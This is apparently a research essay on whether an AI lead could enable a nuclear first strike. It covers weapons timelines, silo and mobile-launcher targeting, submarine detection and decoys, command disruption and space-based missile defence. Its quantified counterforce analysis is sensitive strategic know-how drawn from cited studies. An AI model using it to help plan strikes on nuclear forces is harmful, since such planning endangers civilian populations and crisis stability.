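### Why faster thinking does not make a programme equally fast

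A weapons programme includes work that AI could speed up, such as design and analysis, and work that it could not, such as waiting for a test flight or for concrete to set. If the quick part gets quicker, the slow part takes up more and more of the schedule. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If s is the share of time that AI can speed up and k is how many times faster it makes that share, the whole programme runs

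1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose 70 per cent of a programme's time is cognitive work and AI does it ten times faster. That work now takes 7 per cent of the original time, the other 30 per cent has not changed, and the programme finishes in 37 per cent of the time, 2.7 times faster. If AI did the cognitive work instantly, the programme would still be only 3.3 times faster. Pimpale accepts the principle. Even an infinitely capable AI, he writes, would end up waiting for people to run experiments.

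How much this matters depends on how long weapons take to build now. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that 43 of the Pentagon's major programmes took an average of 132 months (11 years) to reach initial capability. Another 17 that have not reached it are expected to take an average of 149 months, excluding six programmes that have yet to set a new date. Initial capability usually means that some units have the system and can operate it, and a full fleet comes later.

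The table applies Amdahl's law to an 11-year programme.

| Share of time that is cognitive work | Duration if AI does it ten times faster | Duration if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 70 per cent | 4.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 90 per cent | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

The middle row falls inside Pimpale's range of two to five years, so his estimate is not unreasonable even by the Pentagon's standards. Two years is much harder to reach, because cognitive work would have to take up about 90 per cent of the schedule. It also conflicts with his estimate that missile defence, which he thinks makes the whole scheme viable, would take three to five years to build. A state could break out in two years only if it had started building before it had the lead.

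### Testing, production and procurement

GAO attributes delays to immature technology, software faults and poor test results, among other causes. AI could clearly help with software. It might also help with immature technology, but that problem has often defeated the Pentagon's attempts to go faster. Programmes on the Pentagon's rapid pathway are meant to finish within five years, yet 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with technologies that were not ready. Some programmes finished without anything troops could use.

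One GPS program shows both why AI might speed up military projects and why the gains could be limited. The Next Generation Operational Control System, software-heavy ground equipment for controlling GPS satellites, spent over 13 years in development and cost more than $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. Much of the work was programming, which AI already does well, so an optimist could expect a future version to take a fraction of the time. But GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not acting on user feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up, and faster programmers would not have fixed that.

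The American record probably overstates how long a determined state would need to field new weapons. GAO's figures leave out classified programmes, and GAO blames much of the delay on the Pentagon's habit of fixing requirements years in advance, which a government could change. A president who thought nuclear primacy was within reach would have a stronger reason to change it than any previous reformer had. The figures are also weak evidence of how quickly China would field weapons if it had the AI lead.

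Testing would be harder to speed up. Pimpale favours technologies that developers can test cheaply, such as the small "kill vehicle" that an interceptor releases to hit a warhead, or solid-state lasers that work on the ground much as they do in space. Other parts of a first strike would take longer to test. If an underwater drone has to follow a submarine for three weeks, a full trial takes three weeks, however fast an AI analyses the recordings. A state could run many trials at once, but it would have to wait for one to finish before using its results to improve the next.

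Pimpale himself considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty. An AI might design a cheap interceptor quickly, but building hundreds of thousands to a consistent standard depends on workers' unwritten know-how. He expects production lines and the rate of rocket launches, rather than design, to determine when a missile defence is ready.

### What happened with electricity

The history of electricity is another reason to expect delay. Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how armed forces adopted it in *Engines of power*. They treat electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves continually, spreads into many kinds of work and needs changes in other technologies before it has its full effect. The electric dynamo dates from 1866 and the transformer from 1886, but electrical equipment took many decades to spread through military branches. Much of its effect came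 indirectly, by making industry more productive. If AI follows the same path, a lead of two or three years in the best models could end before it had changed much in the armed forces.

Even a slow transformation may not let the laggard catch up. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, raised the possibility that commercial development would spread military AI quickly and leave innovators with little advantage. Ding and Dafoe disagree. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and it fell behind Britain in using electricity across its forces. It kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that did not need such a broad industrial base. On this account, a state with a large civilian AI industry could gain a military advantage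 that lasts for decades. Ding told Asia Experts Forum in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* that he thinks the United States is better placed than China to train the people who would spread AI through the economy.

AI might also spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to rearrange their machines around electric motors, and people had to work out how. AI that can do the work of engineers could do some of the rearranging itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares the arrival of such AI to that of many skilled workers, and notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. This is a fair objection to using the history of electricity to predict how quickly AI will spread. It is a weaker objection to expecting delays from testing, because skilled workers face those too.

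### Could automated factories remove the bottleneck?

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, with smaller gains in fields that rely on slow or costly experiments. But they expect the physical economy to speed up too. If AI can design and control machines that make other machines, the shortage of factory labour that limits Pimpale's savings would disappear.

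*The industrial explosion*, a forum post that sets out this case, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together build copies of themselves about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines build things at the limits of physics. The first stage is the one relevant to Pimpale's timetable, because it needs no robots, but there is little evidence that output would grow so fast in that stage.

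Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the robot stage using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building more factories would achieve little because nobody would be free to work in them. If machines could do the work, the economy could put its output into making more machines. Binder calculates that production would then double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

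He also answers the worry that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works because factories can add workers in parallel. Extra workers do not shorten a programme in which each step depends on the result of the last, so Amdahl's law still limits how soon the first working system appears, even if it no longer limits how many copies follow.

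Growth also starts slowly in Binder's model. He expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four, because the country has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. That is hard to reconcile with the forum post's tenfold growth within a few years. A government could increase weapons production faster by giving it priority over cars and washing machines, since military production is a small part of the economy. Even so, most of the industrial explosion would come after the two to five years that Pimpale allows. Binder also assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, including controlling robots, which is more than Pimpale assumes.

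If such growth did take hold, a head start could give a state a large advantage in production. With output doubling every year, a state two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, though a six-month lead would give it only 1.4 times as much. The state with the best AI might not be the one with the industrial lead. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate because of its greater industrial capacity.

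### How quickly the lagging state could respond

The leader gains a military advantage only if its weapons are ready before the rival's countermeasures. A year's delay in the leader's programme therefore helps the rival as much as finishing those countermeasures a year earlier.

Suppose the leader needs a system that would take ten years to build without AI: seven years of cognitive work and three of tests and construction. If its AI does the cognitive work ten times faster, the system is ready in 3.7 years. If the rival's AI does such work only three times faster, an equally demanding countermeasure would take the rival 5.3 years, leaving it vulnerable for about 1.6 years. The leader's AI is more than three times as fast as the rival's, but its programme is only 1.4 times as fast because both sides still spend three years on tests and construction.

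If the countermeasure is simpler and would take six years without AI, the rival finishes in 3.2 years, before the leader is ready. If the rival takes a year to notice what the leader is doing, it finishes in 4.2 years and is vulnerable for about six months. These estimates also assume that the rival's AI doesn't improve. If the rival matched the leader's present AI within six months, as the measured lag between China and the United States suggests, it would finish sooner.

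Countermeasures are often simpler than the systems they defeat. Pimpale estimates that a state could cover stretches of road with metal mesh and fabric within weeks or months, hiding mobile launchers from satellites that took years to deploy. Building more missiles of an existing design also takes little new research. He concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence against it. Better AI could also help a state hide its forces. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine. It concludes that a decisive lead in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces might be short and hard for either side to recognise while it lasted.

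Pimpale answers that the leader would improve its systems again, faster than the rival could respond. This is persuasive where the improvement is software, such as a better program for telling decoys from warheads, because the leader could send it to satellites already in orbit. It is weaker where each round needs new hardware, which the leader would have to build and launch. A rival could also steal or copy the idea in the meantime. According to another Modern War Institute article, adversaries now reproduce advances in AI within months or even weeks, so the advantage goes to whoever fields them fastest.

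The leader would benefit most if its rival started adapting late, so it has a reason to hide what it is building. Pimpale thinks some preparations could stay secret, and suggests that a state might disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre. He does not think a state could hide large fields of interceptors on the ground or a constellation of interceptors in space. His scheme depends on missile defences that would take years to build, and the rival could observe their construction.

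## Could a first strike find, destroy or cut off every retaliatory weapon?

The third premise is that a military lead would be enough to remove a rival's assured retaliation. The difficulty depends partly on when the attack comes. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons sit in places an attacker already knows: silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and the garrisons where Russia and China park their mobile launchers. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, and reduces it to two hard tasks: finding the few submarines at sea, and destroying everything else before the other side can launch. On 8 March 2026, all six of China's missile submarines were in port, so an attacker would have had none to look for at sea. In a crisis, a state would send out its submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker would have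 to find them all.

### Silos

An attacker knows where the silos are, so destroying them depends mainly on how close its warheads land. The distance at which an explosion can wreck a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving the typical miss distance does as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press therefore put great weight on accuracy. They concluded in 2017 that the United States should improve its ability to strike nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

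Silos became vulnerable long before AI was a concern. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study, which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. He also thinks Lieber and Press made several optimistic assumptions in their 2006 model of a surprise attack on Russia.

A rough calculation shows how silo survival depends on the number of attacking warheads and their accuracy and reliability. Suppose each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and destroying its target silo. Aiming two warheads at each silo raises the chance of destroying it to 96 per cent, if their failures are unrelated. Against China's 350 or so new silos, an American attacker would use 700 warheads, about 40 per cent of those the United States has deployed, and should still expect 14 silos to survive. If better guidance and reliability raised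 each warhead's chance to 95 per cent, the same attack would leave about one silo. Some of the silos may be empty, but an attacker that could not tell which would have to hit them all. Failures may well be related, because one error in the guidance software could leave dozens of silos intact.

The calculation also assumes that the defender won't launch its missiles before they are hit. A state that launches on warning would do so unless the attack arrived before its leaders could assess the warning and give the order. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive that quickly. He calls this the most achievable part of a first strike and the part that depends least on AI. His main doubt is about coordination, because several branches of the armed forces would have to prepare for months and a single leak could put the defender on alert.

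Self-improving AI would therefore do little to make silos more vulnerable, since they are already the most exposed part of an arsenal. But it might make an attacker more willing to consider striking them, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

### Mobile launchers

Pimpale considers mobile launchers easier to find than submarines because they are trucks on roads. The best tool is a radar satellite, which works at night and through cloud. Most radar satellites once could not image moving vehicles, but even commercial ones can now image truck-sized ones. Their main limit is revisit time, the time between successive images of the same place.

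According to Pimpale, radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time, so by the next pass it could be anywhere the roads allow within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a satellite passed every minute, the circle would shrink to about 1.4 square kilometres. Orbits are also predictable, so a crew can stay under cover during each pass and drive in between, unless passes become too frequent for the launcher to reach the next shelter in time.

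Pimpale thinks a state could already build a satellite constellation that tracks trucks across a whole country, even without a lead in AI. The United States is developing one to replace its older radar aircraft and plans the first launches for 2028. AI would mainly help to sort the images, separating missile launchers from other trucks.

Even continuous tracking would not guarantee a hit, since a launcher can keep moving while the attacker's missile is on its way. In ten minutes it could drive nearly 7 kilometres. The attacker would have to correct the missile's aim in flight, hit the launcher while it was parked, or fire extra warheads at the area around it.

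The defender also has cheap ways to hide its launchers. Radar satellites view the ground at an angle, so mountains block their view of some areas, and Russia and China deliberately route many patrols through mountains. A jammer can overwhelm the radar but reveals its own position. If each launcher had four convincing decoys, an attacker that could not tell them apart would need five times as many warheads. But decoys also need crews and fuel, which limits how many a state can operate.

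The attacker could use other sensors. Optical satellites can see straight down into valleys and through the metal mesh that hides a road from radar, but only by day and in clear weather, and cloth over the mesh blocks their view. A laser tuned to exhaust gas might reveal an engine running under the cloth, if engineers could make it sensitive enough to detect one truck from orbit. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnel, or power the launcher with electricity. Pimpale argues that by then a cheap mobile force has become an expensive fixed one, much like the MX missile shelters that the United States considered in the 1980s and then abandoned.

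That would cost a lot, but the defender could still retaliate. Pimpale himself accepts that some launchers might survive if the defender had finished preparing. The covers would be much quicker to build than the satellites, and the American plans are public, so the attacker's best hope is that the defender responds late. That could happen, because satellites that track trucks are also useful in a conventional war, and building them need not look like preparation for a nuclear one.

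### Why the ocean still hides submarines

Submarines have not always been safe at sea. In the later decades of the Cold War, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American microphones on the seabed there detected a submarine's approximate position, and aircraft or other submarines then closed in. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

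That advantage faded as submarines became quieter. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be confident of finding even Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

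Navies search for submarines mostly by listening, but slow submarines make little noise. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage through Japan's southern islands. An array of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a much longer array on the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 kilometres. The seabed array might detect a fast submarine, which is louder, at 90 kilometres, but missile submarines on patrol don't need to move fast. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

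Better software helps only up to a point, because the sea is noisy and submarines are rare. A search requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 produces ten false alarms an hour. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. Conditions also change, and background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

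Active sonar sends a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave.

Some researchers hope to find submarines with radar from space. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which can change the pattern of surface waves enough for radar to detect. American and Soviet scientists worked on the idea from the 1970s, and Chinese scientists have since modelled it. Both the Chinese results and the published American ones show that the chance of detection falls sharply when the wind is strong or when the submarine is slow or deep, and patrolling submarines deliberately stay slow and deep.

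Laser light reaches deeper into water than radar. Pimpale writes that a laser on a satellite could find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, and that China is working on a system meant to reach 500 metres. Clouds block the laser, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day, but the attacker would need clear skies over every patrol area at once. If five patrol areas were each clear a third of the time, independently, all five would be clear together on one or two days a year. Stefanick adds that decoys would be easy to make, because anything about 10 metres across could return a signal like a submarine's.

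A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but existing sensors can detect this from only about a kilometre away. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to work at twice the range. Chinese researchers have reported a far more sensitive instrument that might reach 6 kilometres, which is still very short compared with the size of an ocean. Pimpale's most speculative candidate is a detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. He says nobody knows whether a small enough detector is physically possible.

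### How long a search takes

Stefanick illustrates these ranges with an example in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, which patrol five separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each. The searchers know the boundaries of the areas, travel at 10 kilometres an hour and detect everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms, and nobody interferes with them. These assumptions all favour the searcher.

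Each pair of searchers sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour, so covering one area takes about 63 days. If the missile submarine stayed still, they would be certain to find it by then. But it moves, and may slip into water they have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is then

1 − e^(−t/63),

which rises quickly at first and never reaches 100 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding any one submarine takes about 180 days. Even after those 180 days, the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent, and after 60 days it is about 10 per cent. American submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large, so the same search for them would take years.

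AI could shorten the search by making the sonar more sensitive. Doubling the detection range would halve the search time. Increasing the range tenfold, to 100 kilometres, would cut the search from 180 days to about 18, provided that false alarms did not multiply. Even 18 days is a long time for a state planning a surprise attack to spend hunting submarines in a rival's defended waters.

### Why finding a submarine is not enough

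A first strike requires knowing where all the submarines are at the same moment, so the attacker has to keep tracking each one it finds while it looks for the rest. If it loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 kilometres an hour, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in an area of 45,000 square kilometres, more than 140 times the area a sonar with a 10-kilometre range can cover at once.

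Following a quiet submarine is difficult even from close by. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. To work out the distance, the follower has to take bearings from different places, which means moving faster than its target without becoming loud enough to be heard. American submarines could do this when they were much quieter than Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

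Pimpale expects AI to give a small underwater drone the judgement to track a submarine by itself, and Stefanick agrees that this is a hard part of the problem. The drone would still be limited by power and communication. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved energy source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour. That would take less than two weeks, whereas a submarine can stay out for months, so the drone would have to hand over to another one at a place nobody could predict.

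Stefanick estimates that if drones can signal one another from 10 kilometres away, the attacker needs one every 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take 100,000 drones, plus those in transit or under repair, which he calls impractical. If AI makes hardware cheap, as Pimpale argues it will, the number alone does not rule out such a fleet. At a hypothetical $1 million each, the drones on station would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could spread over several years. But the submarine could hear a signal that carries 10 kilometres, however little the drones cost. If the drones used quieter signals that carried only 1 kilometre, the attacker would need 10 million of them.

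The defender can also use drones and sensors. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby seas that their own ships, aircraft and seabed microphones protect. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the follower within range of friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing. The longer an attacker searches in these waters, the more likely the defender is to find the searcher first. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely as the attacker's to detect their target on any given day, the defender will detect the attacker first three times out of four.

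### What AI could add by combining sensors

Nearly everyone agrees that no single sensor will reveal submarines throughout the oceans, but AI might find them by combining data from many weak sensors. Suppose two sensors of different kinds each raise a false alarm once in every 1,000 looks. If their errors are unrelated, both will raise a false alarm over the same patch of water only once in a million looks. However, if each detects a real submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time.

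Software can do better by comparing the raw data from both sensors before classifying either signal as a detection. A faint wake and a faint sound in the same place might then be convincing together. But the raw data has to be sent to a computer, and it is many orders of magnitude larger than a short report of a contact. Satellites and sensors wired to the shore can send that much data. Doing so is much harder for drones that have to stay quiet under water, so this method suits a state defending its own coast better than one searching far from home.

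More computing power does not remove every limit on finding submarines. Software that tracks several targets has to match each new contact to an earlier one. When false alarms are dense enough, it starts joining them into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density, such software can fail even with unlimited computing power. In published tests on sonar, neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

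Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in the newest study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

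Others are less confident. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study that looked ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that countering detection "may be insuperable". *Fluid Foundations* points out that civilian needs such as climate research increasingly drive the spread of ocean sensors, which could make the sea more transparent without any navy planning it. Asia Times reports a forecast by a researcher named Stupples that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. Chinese articles have claimed that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent, but Asia Times also reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, caution that this would require several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

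Warming oceans may make submarines harder to detect. Warmer surface water bends sound, creating shadow zones that sonar cannot reach, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

### AI as a tool for hiding

The same technology can produce false evidence. Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 RAND study, wrote with his colleague Marjory Blumenthal in 2019 that deception might prove to be AI's "killer app" in war. Geist argues in his later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that AI can help those who hide nuclear forces as well as those who look for them. A system that learns what a submarine sounds like can generate that sound, and if an attacker relies on AI to interpret its sensors, the defender can try to fool that AI.

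False contacts, such as those from decoys, lengthen a search because the searcher has to check each one. If a searcher meets f of them per hour of searching, and each takes h hours to check, the search takes 1 + f × h times as long as it would with none. One false contact every ten hours, with five hours to check each, makes the search one and a half times as long. Ten times as many would make it six times as long, turning the 180 days in Stefanick's example into about three years. AI could cut the checking time. If it could dismiss each decoy in six minutes, the larger number would add only 10 per cent to the original search time.

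The outcome therefore depends on whether decoys become convincing faster than software gets better at detecting them. The defender can record its own submarines from close up, while an attacker may have few good recordings to train its software on. Shallow water also helps the defender, because it filters out the high frequencies that would help distinguish a recording from a real submarine at a distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine to lure pursuers away and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works.

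Stefanick expects AI to add less to deception than Geist does. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine is already an adequate decoy, so he thinks AI will improve deception but not transform it. That seems right for sonar. Geist's point may matter more where the attacker combines many kinds of evidence. A decoy then has to match a submarine's sound, wake and radio traffic at the same time, and AI could make that coordination much easier.

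### Two to four years, or not for twenty?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a network to locate most or all of a rival's submarines in two to four years. His estimate depends on sonar, wake detection, lasers, magnetic sensors and drones all working together, since none is decisive alone. AI would also have to speed up production of the satellites as well as their design. And the network would need a way to deal with sea ice, which neither radar nor lasers can penetrate and under which Russian submarines often patrol.

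Pimpale allows that Stefanick may be right about ordinary progress. But he argues that a large AI lead would let one navy improve much faster than its rival, whereas Stefanick expects both to improve at about the same pace. The attacker could keep updating its software, while a new class of submarine would take the defender five to seven years even with AI's help. Submarine programmes today take decades, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

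This is a good answer to the part of Stefanick's argument that depends on parallel progress. It is much weaker against the part that depends on the sea, because a lead in AI would not thin the clouds or make a slow submarine leave a stronger wake. The defender could also respond before it had new submarines, by sending out more of those it has, patrolling deeper, deploying decoys and jamming the satellites. Pimpale expects the target state to notice the effort. He recalls that China objected strongly when the United States placed a missile-defence system in South Korea to guard against North Korea, because China feared that the system would help to tell real Chinese warheads from decoys.

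The estimate of two to four years is therefore hard to accept for American submarines, which hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, or for Russian ones under the ice. It is more plausible for China, which may have one submarine at sea or none, and whose submarines operate in a roughly known area. Pimpale also makes the attacker's task easier by allowing it to miss a few submarines and rely on missile defence to stop whatever they fire. How much that helps depends on how good the defence is.

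### Could an attacker cut the weapons off from their commanders?

A surviving weapon can retaliate only if its crew receives an order or already has authority to fire. AI seems better suited to blocking those orders than to the other ways of defeating a second strike, because hacking doesn't require factories.

States protect nuclear command and control mainly by sending orders over several independent routes, including satellites, different kinds of radio, aircraft and buried cables, so that an attacker has to disrupt all of them at once. Submarines are the hardest forces to keep in contact with, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Silos are the easiest, because a state can run many cables to them for less than it would cost an enemy to destroy the cables. Pimpale, who thinks first strikes are more likely to succeed than most writers do, concludes that an attacker is unlikely to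 stop all retaliation by cutting communications if the target has prepared. He sees the value of such an attack in delaying retaliation, which would give the attacker's other weapons more time to arrive.

Killing the leadership would not reliably prevent retaliation either, because some states have arranged for someone else to give the order. British missile submarines carry letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. American presidents have delegated some nuclear authority to military officers in the past, although the details are secret. China has not disclosed any such arrangement.

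Russia has a Soviet-era system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Pimpale, it is reportedly still active and would give military officers the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear strike on Moscow. This deters an attack on the leadership by removing most of the benefit. An attacker that wanted a surrender or a negotiated settlement would also have to leave someone alive to agree to it. Pimpale thinks a government that had lost most of its weapons but kept its cities might choose to negotiate.

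Delegation also limits what an attacker gains by cutting communications. A submarine crew that hears nothing from home probably has procedures for establishing whether a war has begun and for acting alone if it has. Losing contact might delay retaliation by hours, but the submarine would still be at sea and armed afterwards.

The cyber threat is the hardest part to judge, because secrecy surrounds both the attackers' skills and the systems they would attack. But nuclear command depends on a great deal of old software, which almost certainly contains undiscovered flaws. AI systems already find such flaws in other software and write programs to exploit them. Many nuclear systems have no connection to the internet, which keeps out most attackers but not all. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, reached computers that were also cut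 off from the internet.

AI's results against ordinary software, or against the simulated networks that developers and governments use to test it, do not show that it could break into nuclear command systems. A test network contains flaws known to be exploitable, and the AI can reach it, explore it and try again after a mistake. An attacker targeting a nuclear system may have no connection to it and no copy of its software. Exploring the system is also dangerous, because a defender that notices the intrusion can fix the flaw and may raise its alert level. Under Russia's published doctrine, a detected intrusion might even lead to a nuclear response.

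Even after a successful intrusion, the attacker could not rehearse the attack on the real system, so it would not know whether its access would work at the decisive moment or whether it covered every route by which an order could travel. AI might make such intrusions more common and more capable, which would be a serious danger to crisis stability in itself. But as a way to prevent retaliation, a cyber attack could at best supplement the destruction of the weapons. The attacker would have to shoot down any missiles it had failed to destroy or cut off from orders.

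## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that an attacker's missile defence would only have to stop the missiles left after a first strike, and he expects only a few dozen to survive. He thinks stopping an intact arsenal will probably remain infeasible, even with advanced AI.

The table shows how much easier that is, assuming the defence has the same chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the rest.

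| Warheads fired in retaliation | If the defence stops 90 per cent | If the defence stops 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (nearly all of China's stockpile) | 60 get through | 6 get through |
| 60 (roughly one Russian submarine's load) | 6 get through | 0.6 get through on average, with a 55 per cent chance that none does |
| 12 | 1.2 get through on average, with a 28 per cent chance that none does | 0.12 get through on average, with an 89 per cent chance that none does |

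The advantage is larger than the table suggests, because a defender with a fixed stock of interceptors can fire more of them at each warhead when there are fewer warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, doubts that a first strike could destroy every weapon or that a shield could stop a full attack, but finds it plausible that the two could work together. It still expects the United States to fail against China, which has its own AI industry and could strengthen its forces in time.

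### Boost, mid-course and re-entry

The boost phase, when a long-range missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is bright, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so a single hit can stop everything it carries. But an interceptor has to be close enough to arrive before the engines stop. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the Hwasong-18, a North Korean solid-fuel missile that burns for about 170 seconds. If North Korea launched it towards Boston from the north-west or north-centre of the country, no interceptor based safely at sea or in the air could reach it in time, even one travelling at 5 kilometres a second. Many Russian and Chinese launch sites are much further inland, so a boost-phase defence against them would have to be in orbit.

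For the next 20 to 30 minutes, the warheads coast through space. In this mid-course phase, interceptors at one or two bases can defend a whole country, and there may be time for a second shot. But warheads are hard to tell from decoys. There is no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys.

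In the terminal phase, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, where air resistance slows the decoys and makes them distinguishable from the warhead. The defence then has less than a minute, so its interceptors must already be near the target. The American Sprint missile of the 1960s and 1970s reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, yet a large city might have needed several batteries. Terminal defences can protect a few places, but an attacker can aim at an undefended city instead.

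### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of range

A satellite in low orbit can't stay above a launch site because it circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it. A space-based defence therefore needs enough satellites for one to be nearby whenever a missile takes off.

The American Physical Society estimates that it would take 400 orbiting interceptors to keep at least one in range of a Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel missile, at all times. Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to work out where the missile is going. An interceptor then has 220 seconds to hit it, enough to reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 3 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the band between 45 degrees north and south over which the interceptors orbit. More than 99 per cent of them are therefore out of range at any moment.

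Against the Hwasong-18, the interceptor has only 120 seconds. The area it can cover is roughly proportional to the square of the time available, so the defence needs about four times as many satellites. Allowing someone thirty seconds to decide whether to fire would more than double that number.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
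|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take 1,600 interceptors, provided that the system fires automatically, every interceptor works, and the United States leaves Alaska and its northernmost cities undefended. Stopping one Hwasong-15 would take a quarter as many. Writers often cite 1,600 as the number needed to stop one North Korean missile, but the figure is older than both of these missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2003) took it from an earlier study by the same society, which considered a single solid-fuel missile.

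The table also shows why massed launches are effective. Ten missiles fired together from one place require ten times as many interceptors in orbit as a single missile, because interceptors on the far side of the world cannot help. But new satellites move into range about every 200 seconds, and Pimpale estimates that a submarine fires about one missile a minute. The defence would therefore have to deal with three or four missiles before more interceptors arrived, rather than the whole load at once. If a crew could fire faster, the defence would lose much of this advantage.

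### The American defence today

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They work by ramming a warhead in the middle phase of its flight. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* says they were designed to stop missiles from states such as North Korea, not advanced Russian or Chinese ones.

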